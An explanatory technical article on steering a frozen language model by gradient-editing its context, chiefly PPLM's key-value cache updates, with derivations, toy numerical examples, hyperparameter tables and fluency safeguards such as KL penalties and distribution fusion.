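# Steering a frozen language model by optimising its context instead of its weights

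## What a frozen model's context is and why it can be optimised

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Steering the model means shifting those probabilities so that its output has a desired property, such as a topic, a tone or a correct answer to a problem. The usual way is further training, which changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. Another way is to freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and use gradients to adjust the continuous vectors that serve as its context. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), did this to make GPT-2, a model with 345 million weights, write about a chosen topic or in a chosen mood. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning,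 optimising the context separately for each question.

### The next-token distribution

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network produces one score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a case with only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns logits uᵢ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

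pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here the result is the next-token distribution 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. Anything that changes the logits therefore steers the text, and the effect accumulates because each token the program draws becomes part of the context for later ones.

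### Attention and the key-value cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer of the model in turn replaces that vector with a new one. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. A final matrix converts the newest token's hidden state at the last layer into logits.

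Every layer has two parts. A feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, and self-attention combines information across tokens. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-attention is the only operation that does this.

Self-attention multiplies each hidden state by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of the newest token determines which tokens are relevant to it, the keys are what the query is compared with, and the values hold the content that passes on. For the token at position t, the computation has three steps:

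1. Take the dot product of its query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every token up to and including itself, and divide by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
2. Apply softmax to these scores, which gives positive weights aₜᵢ that sum to one.
3. Output the weighted average of the values, Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ.

A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so they don't contribute to the sum. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √d because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. Each transformer layer runs several of these computations in parallel, eight in the original design.

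Changing a key affects the output differently from changing a value. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Changing the first key until its score drops to 0 makes the weights equal, while changing the first value leaves the weights alone and alters the content being averaged. Laus and colleagues studied accidental changes, the rounding errors from storing keys and values at low precision, but the algebra is the same for deliberate ones. A change to a key matters only through its alignment with the query, while a change to a value affects the output linearly, in proportion to the token's attention weight. Small changes to a token that already receives almost no weight do almost nothing, so changing some parts of the context affects the output far more than changing others.

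The formula also explains why programs keep a key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that the sum contains only the newest query, along with the keys and values of every token so far. A program therefore stores each token's keys and values once, reuses them at every later step, and discards old queries. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), one token takes up 0.33 megabytes in the cache of Llama-3-70B and 0.82 megabytes in that of the smaller but older Llama-2-13B, which does not share keys and values among groups of queries. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 160,000 and 410,000 numbers.

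Dathathri and colleagues write the whole process as a recurrence. Let Hₜ be the cache, meaning the keys and values at all layers, and xₜ the current token. Then

(oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁) = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where oₜ₊₁ is the vector from which the model computes its logits. Apart from the current token, nothing from the past reaches the next prediction except through Hₜ. If a program alters Hₜ and leaves everything else alone, the model continues as it would have after a somewhat different past. Dathathri and colleagues describe such edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

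### Gradients for the context

A gradient measures how fast a score changes as each adjustable number changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the score through every operation in the network. In ordinary training, the score is a loss, the negative log-probability of the actual next token. The optimiser adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

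Nothing in this procedure is specific to weights. To find how a weight in the fifth layer affects the loss, backpropagation must first find how that layer's output affects the loss. It therefore already computes derivatives for activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a given input, which include keys and values. If the score is a function s(φ, c) of weights φ and context c, fine-tuning changes φ using contexts from the training data, while context optimisation holds φ constant and changes c. Context optimisation still needs a backward pass through the network.

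Prompting is a familiar way to redirect a model through context alone. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a prompt changes the context and the activations but leaves the weights untouched. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives a minimal example, in which putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" far more probable. But a prompt consists of discrete tokens, with no points between them, so a gradient cannot move it by a small amount, and finding a good prompt requires searching over combinations of tokens.

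Learned vectors remove this obstacle. A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors placed before the input at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors. These vectors can take any value, including those of real words, so a soft prompt can do everything a text prompt of the same length can do, and more. Li and Liang learned a prefix, which supplies vectors at every layer, not just the embedding layer. They define the activations at prefix positions as rows of a trainable matrix, and the frozen model computes the activations at all other positions as usual.

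*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prefix in terms of keys and values. A prefix is in effect a set of cached keys and values that do not derive from any token's hidden state. Prefix positions need no queries because the model computes nothing there.

### Control as a conditional distribution

What should an optimiser aim for when it adjusts the context? Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, set two demands: the text must meet the control condition, and it must remain fluent, helpful and varied. Bayes' rule expresses both the condition and the need for plausible text in one line. Write a for the wanted attribute and x for a text. Then

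p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

The left side is the goal, the distribution of texts that have the attribute. On the right, p(x) is the probability that the frozen model gives to the text, and p(a | x) is the probability that the text has the attribute. The two sides are proportional (∝) because the omitted factor, 1/p(a), is the same for every text. A separate attribute model, which can be very small, supplies p(a | x). Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a post by members of the PPLM team, compares the attribute model and the frozen model to a field mouse steering a woolly mammoth, a weight ratio of about 1 to 100,000.

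Take the task of continuing "The potato" as science writing. Without steering, GPT-2 went on to combo breads and garlic mash. With PPLM and a list of science words, it wrote that the potato "was once thought to have no health problems" and went on to cite researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Some invented numbers show how the formula favours the second kind of text:

| Continuation of "The potato" | Frozen model, p(x) | Attribute model, p(a given x) | Product | Share after normalising |
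|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | about 1/3 |
| A report on nutrition research | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | about 2/3 |
| A string of unconnected science words | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00000099 | below 1/100,000 |

The string of science words has the highest attribute score of the three, but it ends up with almost no weight because the frozen model assigns it such a low probability. An optimiser that maximised p(a | x) alone would favour it.

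The table is easy to fill in for three texts, but filling it in for every text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens. Methods that optimise context therefore approximate the target distribution. Logarithms make this easier because log p(x | a) equals log p(x) + log p(a | x) plus a constant, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. One can add the gradient of log p(x), which favours ordinary text, to the gradient of log p(a | x), which favours the attribute, and follow the total.

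### Divergence, perplexity and fine-tuning

Tests of whether steered text has stayed close to normal often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution p is from another distribution q. It is defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when p gives high probability to tokens that q makes very unlikely. In steering, p and q are usually the next-token distributions with and without the change to the context, and a KL penalty adds a multiple of their divergence to the loss that the optimiser minimises.

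Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 40 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity is only a rough sign of good writing. Jurafsky and Martin warn that always picking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive text, which has very low perplexity. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged doubts about perplexity and also collected human ratings of fluency.

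Fine-tuning, the standard that context methods are measured against, continues training on examples of the wanted output, which produces a new set of weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, a fully fine-tuned copy is 350 gigabytes, and every task needs its own. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which makes the change much smaller. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a full update has about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 between them. At that rank, updating only two kinds of attention matrix shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

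LoRA counts as fine-tuning here, although Hu and colleagues describe the original weights as frozen, because the matrix that multiplies the input is the sum W₀ + BA, which can be merged into a single new weight matrix before use.

### Three choices that organise the field

Methods that optimise context differ in which vectors they change. PPLM changes keys and values that are already in the cache, and prefix-tuning adds new ones in front. Other methods add an offset to a hidden state. If the offset is added at a middle layer, it also changes the keys and values that later layers compute and cache for that token. LatentSeek, introduced in *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), adjusts hidden states after the last layer, where no keys or values remain to be computed, so its changes affect later text only through the tokens they cause the model to produce.

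The second choice is whether to optimise at every token, once for each query, or once in advance. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), distinguishes more broadly between optimisation during training, which typically changes the model's parameters, and optimisation during use, which changes a latent state or the generated sequence while the weights stay mostly fixed. Prefix-tuning has features of both, since the prefix is trained in advance but the model's own weights don't change.

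The computation required depends largely on when the optimisation happens. Optimising for each query requires repeated backward passes whenever a question arrives, which is why Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object to LatentSeek in *Amortized Latent Steering*. They replace the loop with one vector computed beforehand, the average difference between hidden states from successful and unsuccessful answers. Applying this vector takes little computation, but the vector cannot be fitted to each question.

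The third choice is the signal, which may come from a classifier or word list that scores an attribute, from example texts whose probability the optimiser raises, or from a reward (a single number that rates the quality of an output).

| Method | Source | Vectors that change | Timing | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Dathathri and colleagues | Cached keys and values | At every token | Word list or small classifier |
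| Prefix-tuning | Li and Liang | A prefix at every layer | Once, in advance | Example texts |
| LatentSeek | Li and colleagues | Hidden states after the last layer | For each question | The model's own rating of its answer |

The choice of score affects when to update the context and how to compute the gradient. A word list can score the next-token distribution before the program samples a token, so it suits an update at every step. A rating of a finished answer suits an update per query. Such a rating also depends on sampled tokens, which are discrete, and ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling. LatentSeek therefore estimates its gradient from sampled answers and their rewards, whereas PPLM can differentiate its attribute model directly.

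## How a gradient step on the cache changes the next word

When PPLM steers with a word list, its score is the logarithm of the total probability of the listed words under the next-token distribution. Every operation between the cache and the score is differentiable, so a backward pass can compute how a small change to each cached key and value would raise or lower the score.

### One token, step by step

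Suppose GPT-2 has produced a text that ends in the token xₜ, and the cache Hₜ holds the keys and values of the past. Dathathri and colleagues introduce an offset ΔH, which has the same shape as the cache and starts at zero. To choose the next token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs an ordinary forward pass, which gives the unsteered next-token distribution p.
2. It runs xₜ through the model again with the cache H + ΔH, and the attribute model computes the score S = log p(a | x) from the result.
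3. It runs a backward pass from S to the cache, which gives the gradient ∇S with respect to ΔH.
4. It moves ΔH a short distance along that gradient.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made m updates.
6. It runs one more forward pass with the finished offset, which gives the steered distribution p̃, and samples the next token.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇S / ‖∇S‖^γ

Here α is the step size, ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient, and the exponent γ determines how strongly that length affects the step. Each layer has its own norm. In pseudocode, leaving out some details of normalisation that come later:

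```
p = softmax(W · LM(x_t, unedited cache))      # ordinary forward pass
ΔH = 0
repeat m times:
    o = LM(x_t, H + ΔH)                       # forward pass
    S = attribute_score(softmax(W · o))
    G = gradient of S with respect to ΔH      # backward pass
    set G to zero outside the last w tokens
    for each layer l:
        ΔH[l] = ΔH[l] + α · G[l] / norm(G[l])^γ
o, H = LM(x_t, H + ΔH)                        # final forward pass
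p_steered = softmax(W · o)
draw x_{t+1} from p_steered
```

The full method also subtracts a KL penalty from S and mixes p̃ with p before sampling, two measures that keep the text fluent.

The last forward pass returns a cache that contains the edits, and the next token starts from that cache. This is clearest in *run pplm*, Uber AI's public script for the method, which resets the offset to zero for each new token but keeps the changes that earlier offsets made to the past. The script gets the unsteered distribution p by running the plain text through the model separately, so it works with two versions of the past, one edited and one not.

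PPLM changes only the cache, H. The script turns off gradients for all of GPT-2's weights before it generates anything, and the current token, xₜ, is already part of the text. The hidden states and queries for xₜ differ from pass to pass only because the cache has changed. Dathathri and colleagues restrict the update to the cache because later predictions depend on the past only through it. An edited key or value stays in the cache and affects every later token that attends to it, whereas an offset added directly to the logits would affect only one draw.

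In both the original paper and the code, PPLM adds ΔH to the cached keys and values at every layer. Some later descriptions put it elsewhere. For example, *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) adds an offset to the last hidden state, just before the model computes its logits, and describes PPLM as doing the same. The two designs behave differently because an offset added after the last layer, as in LatentSeek, never enters the cache.

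### The gradients for one attention head

What the backward pass does to the cache is easiest to follow in a single attention head. Let q be the newest token's query, and let kⱼ and vⱼ be the key and value of token j. The head computes

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d,  a = softmax(s),  o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j (the plain letter a in p(a | x) still stands for the attribute). Write g for the gradient of S with respect to the head's output o. It points in the direction in which a small change to o would raise the score fastest. Backpropagation starts at the score, so by the time it reaches this head it has already computed g, and g includes the effect of every later layer.

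*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives these gradients for a head in ordinary training. The same algebra applies to PPLM, except that PPLM adds the gradient to raise a score instead of subtracting it to lower a loss. PPLM also reruns only the newest token, so each head's gradient comes from a single query rather than a sum over the queries at all positions.

The values come first. The output is a weighted sum of them, so moving vⱼ by a small amount moves o by aⱼ times that amount. Hence

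∂S/∂vⱼ = aⱼ g

The keys take three steps because they act through the attention weights. Increasing the weight aⱼ on its own would change the score at the rate g·vⱼ. But softmax weights sum to one, so raising one score sⱼ lowers the weights of all the other tokens. The derivative of softmax is ∂aₖ/∂sⱼ = aₖ(δₖⱼ − aⱼ), where δₖⱼ is 1 if k = j and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

∂S/∂sⱼ = aⱼ (g·vⱼ − Σₖ aₖ g·vₖ) = aⱼ (vⱼ − o)·g

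Finally, sⱼ depends on kⱼ through the dot product with q, divided by √d, so

∂S/∂kⱼ = aⱼ ((vⱼ − o)·g) q / √d

Every value moves in the same direction, g, and moves further if its token receives more attention. Keys move only along the line of the query. A key moves towards the query if its token's value is better for the score than the current average o, and away from it if the value is worse. If the value is exactly as good as the average, the key does not move, however much attention the token receives.

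Agarwal and colleagues call the difference from the average an "advantage". They also describe a feedback loop between the two updates. Attention shifts to a helpful value, the larger weight gives that value a larger gradient, and the next update makes it even more helpful. PPLM repeats this loop only a few times per token, but the edited cache carries over, so the effect can continue across tokens.

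The backward pass of *FlashAttention* (2022), a method for computing attention with less memory, uses the same expressions as this derivation. In newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), the backward pass must then sum the key and value gradients over the heads that share them. A shared value therefore moves according to the summed gradient, and opposite gradients from two heads partly cancel. PPLM's original experiments did not involve this summing because they used GPT-2, which has separate keys and values for every head.

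### A three-word example

A toy model has one layer, one head and a vocabulary of three words: "court", "atom" and "the". The cache holds two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the head gives each an attention weight of 0.5. The final matrix has the rows (1, 0) for "court", (0, 1) for "atom" and (1, 1) for "the". A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the head's output.

The output is (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two values, so the logits are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.274, 0.274 and 0.452.

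Now let the score be log p(atom). Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 minus the probability for "atom" and minus the probability for each other word, which gives (−0.274, 0.726, −0.452). Multiplying each number by its word's row and adding up gives the gradient for the head's output:

g = −0.274 (1, 0) + 0.726 (0, 1) − 0.452 (1, 1) = (−0.726, 0.274)

The second number is fairly small because moving the output in that direction would raise "the" along with "atom".

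Each value has the gradient 0.5 g = (−0.363, 0.137). One step of size 1, without normalisation, changes the first value to (0.637, 0.137) and the second to (−0.363, 1.137). Their average is now (0.137, 0.637), the logits are 0.137, 0.637 and 0.774, and the probabilities are 0.220, 0.363 and 0.417. "Atom" was as likely as "court" before the step and is now 1.65 times as likely.

For a small step, the gradient predicts that log p(atom) will rise by the step size times ‖g‖² Σⱼ aⱼ². The predicted rise here is 0.30, close to the actual rise of 0.28. The same step has a larger effect when attention is concentrated, because Σⱼ aⱼ² is larger. If one token had all the weight, this factor would be 1 instead of 0.5.

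Of the other two words, "court" loses about a fifth of its probability and "the" loses only 8 per cent, because the row for "the" overlaps with the row for "atom". In a real model, words related to the target can gain probability for the same reason. Dathathri and colleagues saw this with their science list, when "question" and "philosophers" appeared in a steered text before any word from the list.

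To see what keys do, let each key be a single number that starts at zero, with q = 1 and d = 1. The formula gives key gradients of −0.25 and 0.25. After one step of size 1 on the keys alone, the attention weights are 0.378 and 0.622, and the probability of "atom" rises to 0.309.

| Update, one step of size 1 | Attention weights | Head output | court | atom | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.452 |
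| Values only | 0.50, 0.50 | (0.14, 0.64) | 0.220 | 0.363 | 0.417 |
| Keys only | 0.38, 0.62 | (0.38, 0.62) | 0.241 | 0.309 | 0.450 |
| Keys and values | 0.38, 0.62 | (0.01, 0.76) | 0.191 | 0.402 | 0.408 |

Changing only the keys limits how far the output can move. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so with the values unchanged, the output must lie between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Even if all the attention went to the second token, "atom" would reach only 0.422. Value updates can move the output outside that range, so they are more powerful, but they can also more easily produce activations unlike any that ordinary text would cause.

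When both move, "atom" gains 0.128, slightly more than 0.124, the sum of the separate gains. This is the feedback loop on a small scale, because the extra attention goes to a value that the same step has made more favourable to "atom".

A real model differs from this example mostly in scale. GPT-2 medium, which Dathathri and colleagues used, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and a change in one layer alters the queries in all the layers above it. Backpropagation accounts for all of this in one pass, but only to first order, so the gradient is accurate only for small steps. This is one reason to recompute it for each update instead of taking a single large step.

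### Step size, exponent and number of updates

Dathathri and colleagues used different settings for word lists and for classifiers:

| Task | Updates per token, m | Step size, α | Exponent, γ | Cached tokens changed, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, with a word list | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | Last 5 |
| Sentiment, with a classifier | 10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | All |
| Removing toxicity, with a classifier | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | All |

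The length of a step in each layer is α‖∇S‖^(1−γ), so γ = 0 would give the plain gradient multiplied by α, while γ = 1 gives a step of length α whatever the size of the gradient. The ten sentiment updates can therefore move each layer's cache by at most 0.3 in total for each generated token, and by less if they point in different directions.

Normalised steps are much smaller than the one in the three-word example. In that example, a step of length 0.03 on the values would raise the probability of "atom" only from 0.274 to 0.279, and ten such steps would raise it to about 0.32. In GPT-2, each update takes such a step in every layer at once.

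The script stores a layer's keys and values in the same array, so one norm covers both. Normalisation therefore changes the length of a layer's step but keeps the proportion between its key and value updates. Each layer has its own norm, so a layer with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

The step size, α, is the main control over the strength of steering, and setting it to zero gives back the original GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues show the effect of raising it by using the science word list to steer texts that begin with "The potato". At α = 0.0001 and 0.001, the model still described an edible plant. At 0.01, it wrote the passage about the Johns Hopkins researchers, and at 0.02 it described a study of a gene for taste. At 0.05, it soon began repeating the word "experiment". The useful range was narrow in this case, with less than a tenfold increase between clear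 steering and collapse.

More updates have a similar effect to larger ones. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, and varied the step size and the number of updates. Small values of both were enough for positive replies. Negative replies were harder to get, and fewer combinations kept them fluent. Once the two settings together passed a threshold, the replies stopped being fluent. The right strength therefore depends on how far the attribute is from what the model would have written anyway. Dathathri and colleagues likewise had to double or triple α for odd pairings such as a pizza and the military.

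Settings also do not transfer well between versions of the model. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that the best values for the public version differ from those in the paper by roughly a factor of 5, because that version uses a different copy of GPT-2 and different classifiers. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) ran into this problem when trying to reproduce the method. With the settings unchanged, only one of three continuations of "The potato" contained a word from the military list. After the team increased the step size and the KL penalty, all three did, though none really connected potatoes with the military.

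### Which tokens change, and by how much

When steering with a word list, Dathathri and colleagues change the keys and values of only the last five tokens. The script implements this window as a mask that multiplies the gradient by one inside it and by zero outside. However, the mask has its ones at the start of the sequence, so once the text is longer than the window, the script edits the first five cached tokens instead of the last five. It applies the mask before computing the norm, so tokens outside the window do not affect the length of the step. In GPT-2 medium, each cached token consists of 49,152 numbers, because each of the 24 layers stores 1,024 for keys and 1,024 for values. Updating five tokens therefore adjusts about 246,000 numbers.

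A window over the last five tokens also limits how many times the program can change each token's keys and values. A token stays in the window for only five generation steps, so with m = 3 its keys and values change at most 15 times. Without a window, the program would edit the first words of the prompt again for every token it generates, making 150 updates to them after 50 tokens. The script's mask causes the same repeated editing of the first five tokens. Dathathri and colleagues report that the five-token window made text steered by word lists more fluent.

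With a classifier, they update the whole history. They give no reason, but one relevant difference is that a word list scores only the next word, while the classifier bases its judgement on an average over the hidden states of the entire text. The script's default window length is 0, which means the whole history, so anyone who uses a word list has to set the window explicitly.

Word lists have a second special rule, which concerns normalisation. The aim is for a listed word to appear at least once in a passage, and a program that pushed equally hard at every token would produce far too many of them. The formula with γ = 1.5 would be even worse, since it makes steps longer when the gradient is small. Dathathri and colleagues therefore divide by the largest gradient norm so far, M, in place of the current one. The length of a step becomes

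α ‖∇S‖ / M^γ

Suppose the largest gradient norm so far is 0.25 and the current one is 0.01. Normalising by the current norm would give a step of length 10α, while normalising by the largest gives 0.08α. The script therefore takes substantial steps only when the gradient is large compared with earlier ones. It keeps a separate maximum for each layer and uses this rule only for word lists.

Dathathri and colleagues say the rule makes updates smaller when a listed word is less likely to appear. The formula for the score does not produce this by itself. If the listed words have a total probability P, the gradient on the logit of a listed word w is p(w)(1 − P)/P. In the one-word example this is 1 − p(atom), which is largest when the word is improbable. If gradients do shrink where a listed word would not fit, the cause must lie in the layers between the cache and the logits, where the context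 may leave the cache little influence over those words. The formula does imply that the gradient shrinks as P approaches 1. Under the rule, the updates shrink with it, so the program stops changing the cache once a listed word is nearly certain. Dividing by the current norm would keep the steps at full length or longer.

### What one token costs

Counting passes through the model gives an estimate of the cost. Each generated token needs one ordinary forward pass, m forward and m backward passes for the updates, and one final forward pass. That makes about 2m + 2 passes over a single token, compared with one for unsteered generation:

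| Setting | Estimated passes per generated token | For a text of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 50 |
| Word list, m = 3 | 8 | 400 |
| Classifier, m = 10, without its extra passes | 22 | 1,100 |

The estimate counts a backward pass as the same amount of compute as a forward pass. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as much, because it computes two gradients for every weight matrix, one for the activations and one for the weights. PPLM leaves the weights frozen, so it computes only the activation gradients.

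Steering with a classifier takes more computation than the table shows. The program feeds the model an average of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so that the classifier can score the text that would follow from the current distribution. It then backpropagates through that pass too, which adds two passes per update, for a total of about 42 with m = 10. The script also runs the entire text through the model again for every new token to obtain the unsteered distribution, although a second, unedited cache would reduce this to a single token.

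Actual running times can be far longer than the number of passes suggests. On one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, Madotto and colleagues measured 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM, against 0.123 seconds for the same model with small trained modules in place of the gradient updates. PPLM took about 1,200 times as long, much more than 22 or even 42 passes can explain, so most of the difference in their test probably came from the settings or the software.

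## What keeps steered text fluent

The gradient steps described above only raise the attribute score. With a word list, the score is highest when the listed words have a total probability of 1, which would produce text made entirely of those words. A classifier is trained on ordinary sentences, so its score is unreliable for hidden states unlike the ones those sentences produce. An optimiser that can change the cache freely may still produce such states, because it makes whatever changes raise the score.

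In image recognition, likewise, a computed pattern that looks like noise to a person can make a classifier nearly certain that it shows some object. Dathathri and colleagues warn that their updates, left unchecked, would quickly produce such "fooling examples" as the text moves into regions of low probability.

A more accurate attribute model would not remove the difficulty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why for reinforcement learning. If a model is trained only to maximise a reward, the optimal model gives all its probability to the text with the highest reward, or to the few texts that tie for it, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak et al. call this distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarisation and dialogue.

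### From steering to collapse

In the step-size sweep on "The potato" with the science list, the text stayed readable up to a step size of 0.04. By then its content was already wrong, with the potato described as having a structure called "an electron spin resonance". At 0.05 the text collapsed into "experiment" after one sensible question, and at 0.1 it did so after seven words.

The sweep shows only one sample per step size, so 0.04 is not a safe limit. Dathathri and colleagues print two samples that collapsed at 0.03, one into "experiment" and the other into "science". Odd pairings of prompt and topic needed step sizes of 0.02 or 0.03, so their useful range overlaps with the range where collapse begins. A text about a pizza restaurant, steered towards space, described "an outdoor space space space".

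PPLM has several safeguards to keep steered text fluent. The KL penalty and early stopping change the offset ΔH, so they also affect later tokens that attend to the edited cache. The other safeguards don't change the offset, but affect which tokens or finished texts are chosen.

### Safeguards that change the offset

With the KL penalty, each update follows the gradient of

log p(a | x) − λ KL(p̃ ‖ p)

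where p̃ is the steered next-token distribution, p is the original one, and λ is 0.01 in all the main experiments.

After one step on the values in the three-word example, the KL divergence from the original distribution, with one term each for "court", "atom" and "the", is

0.220 log(0.220/0.274) + 0.363 log(0.363/0.274) + 0.417 log(0.417/0.452) ≈ 0.020

The penalty multiplied by λ is 0.0002, while the score rose by 0.28. The penalty also has no effect on the first update, because the two distributions start out equal, where KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. It pushes them back together only after they have separated.

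A short calculation shows how weak λ = 0.01 is. Suppose the cache could produce any next-token distribution, and let the listed words have a total probability of P₀ without steering and P with it. The cheapest way to reach P, in KL terms, is to scale all listed words by one factor and all other words by another. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero then gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) + 1/(λP)

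At λ = 0.01, the log-odds of drawing a listed word rise by at least 100, which makes a listed word practically certain at every step. At λ = 1, a 1 per cent chance of drawing a listed word would rise to about 28 per cent. PPLM's penalty therefore cannot prevent collapse by itself. The optimiser does more to protect the text by taking only a few short steps and never getting close to the maximum.

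Early stopping limits the steps further. Dathathri and colleagues reran the collapsed samples with the same settings but updated the cache only for the first 20 tokens. One sample had begun with "The potato chip experiment" and then become repetitive. With early stopping, the text instead defined a "chip experiment" as a way to measure how easily food turns into a drug, which is grammatical but makes little sense. After the twentieth token, no new updates steer the text towards the topic, so only the words already written and the edits already in the cache can sustain it. Early stopping also cannot help a text that collapses within its first 20 tokens.

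### Safeguards that act on sampling

Geometric-mean fusion mixes the two distributions just before the program draws a token:

p_fused(w) = p̃(w)^η p(w)^(1−η) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one. An exponent η of 1 gives the steered distribution and 0 gives the original. Dathathri and colleagues found that values between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. Because the formula multiplies powers of probabilities, it is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the two sets of logits. In the three-word example, η = 0.9 gives probabilities of 0.226, 0.354 and 0.421. Fusion lowers the ratio of the probability of "atom" to that of "court" from 1.65 after the step to 1.57.

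Fusion is a mild correction. At η = 0.9, it multiplies a word's steered weight by p(w)^0.1, which is 0.79 for a word with an original probability of 0.1 and 0.25 for a word with an original probability of one in a million. The rarer word therefore loses only about two thirds of its weight relative to the other. Fusion also cannot undo a collapse onto a single word. If steering has raised a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.999 and the other words have kept their proportions, the fused probability is still 0.996.

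Repetition weakens both fusion and the KL penalty, because p depends on the text so far. Once "experiment" has appeared several times in a row, the original model may also assign a high probability to it appearing again. The two distributions are then similar, so neither safeguard corrects the repetition.

Fusing token by token also differs from fusing the probabilities of whole texts. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for a related operation, raising one model's probabilities to a power. Applying the power to whole sequences tends to preserve coherence, but exact sampling from the resulting distribution is intractable. It is easy to apply the power at each token instead, but this gives a different distribution.

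The program also draws only from the ten most probable tokens and discards repetitive texts. To measure repetition, it counts the distinct single words, consecutive pairs and consecutive triples in a passage, divides each count by the passage's length, and averages the three results. For example, a 20-word passage with ten different words followed by "experiment" ten times has 11 distinct words, 11 distinct pairs and 11 distinct triples. Its score is 0.55, well below the thresholds PPLM uses.

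| Task | KL weight, λ | Fusion exponent, η | Samples per batch | Lowest accepted distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Other topics | 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | 0.01 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Removing toxicity | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | No filter |

The filter matters most when the program also reranks its samples by attribute score. A text that repeats "science" forty times scores well on a science word list, so reranking alone would tend to pick the collapsed samples. But the filter can only choose among the samples it receives, and it does not detect nonsense that uses varied words.

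Even with these measures in place, annotators rated steered text as less fluent on average. In the topic experiments, unsteered GPT-2 averaged 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.39 for gradient steering with a single sample and 3.52 with filtering and reranking. The drop varied by topic. Single samples about religion fell from 3.66 to 3.20 despite the stronger fusion, while samples steered towards the military did not drop. Sentiment steering reduced fluency more, from 3.54 to 2.79 for single samples and to 3.29 with filtering and reranking. The experiment always combined filtering with reranking, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

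### Why PPLM does not sample from the exact conditional distribution

The stated target is p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x). PPLM borrows its approach from Langevin sampling, a way to draw samples from a distribution π whose gradient is known. A Langevin sampler repeats the update

y ← y + (ε/2) ∇log π(y) + √ε ξ

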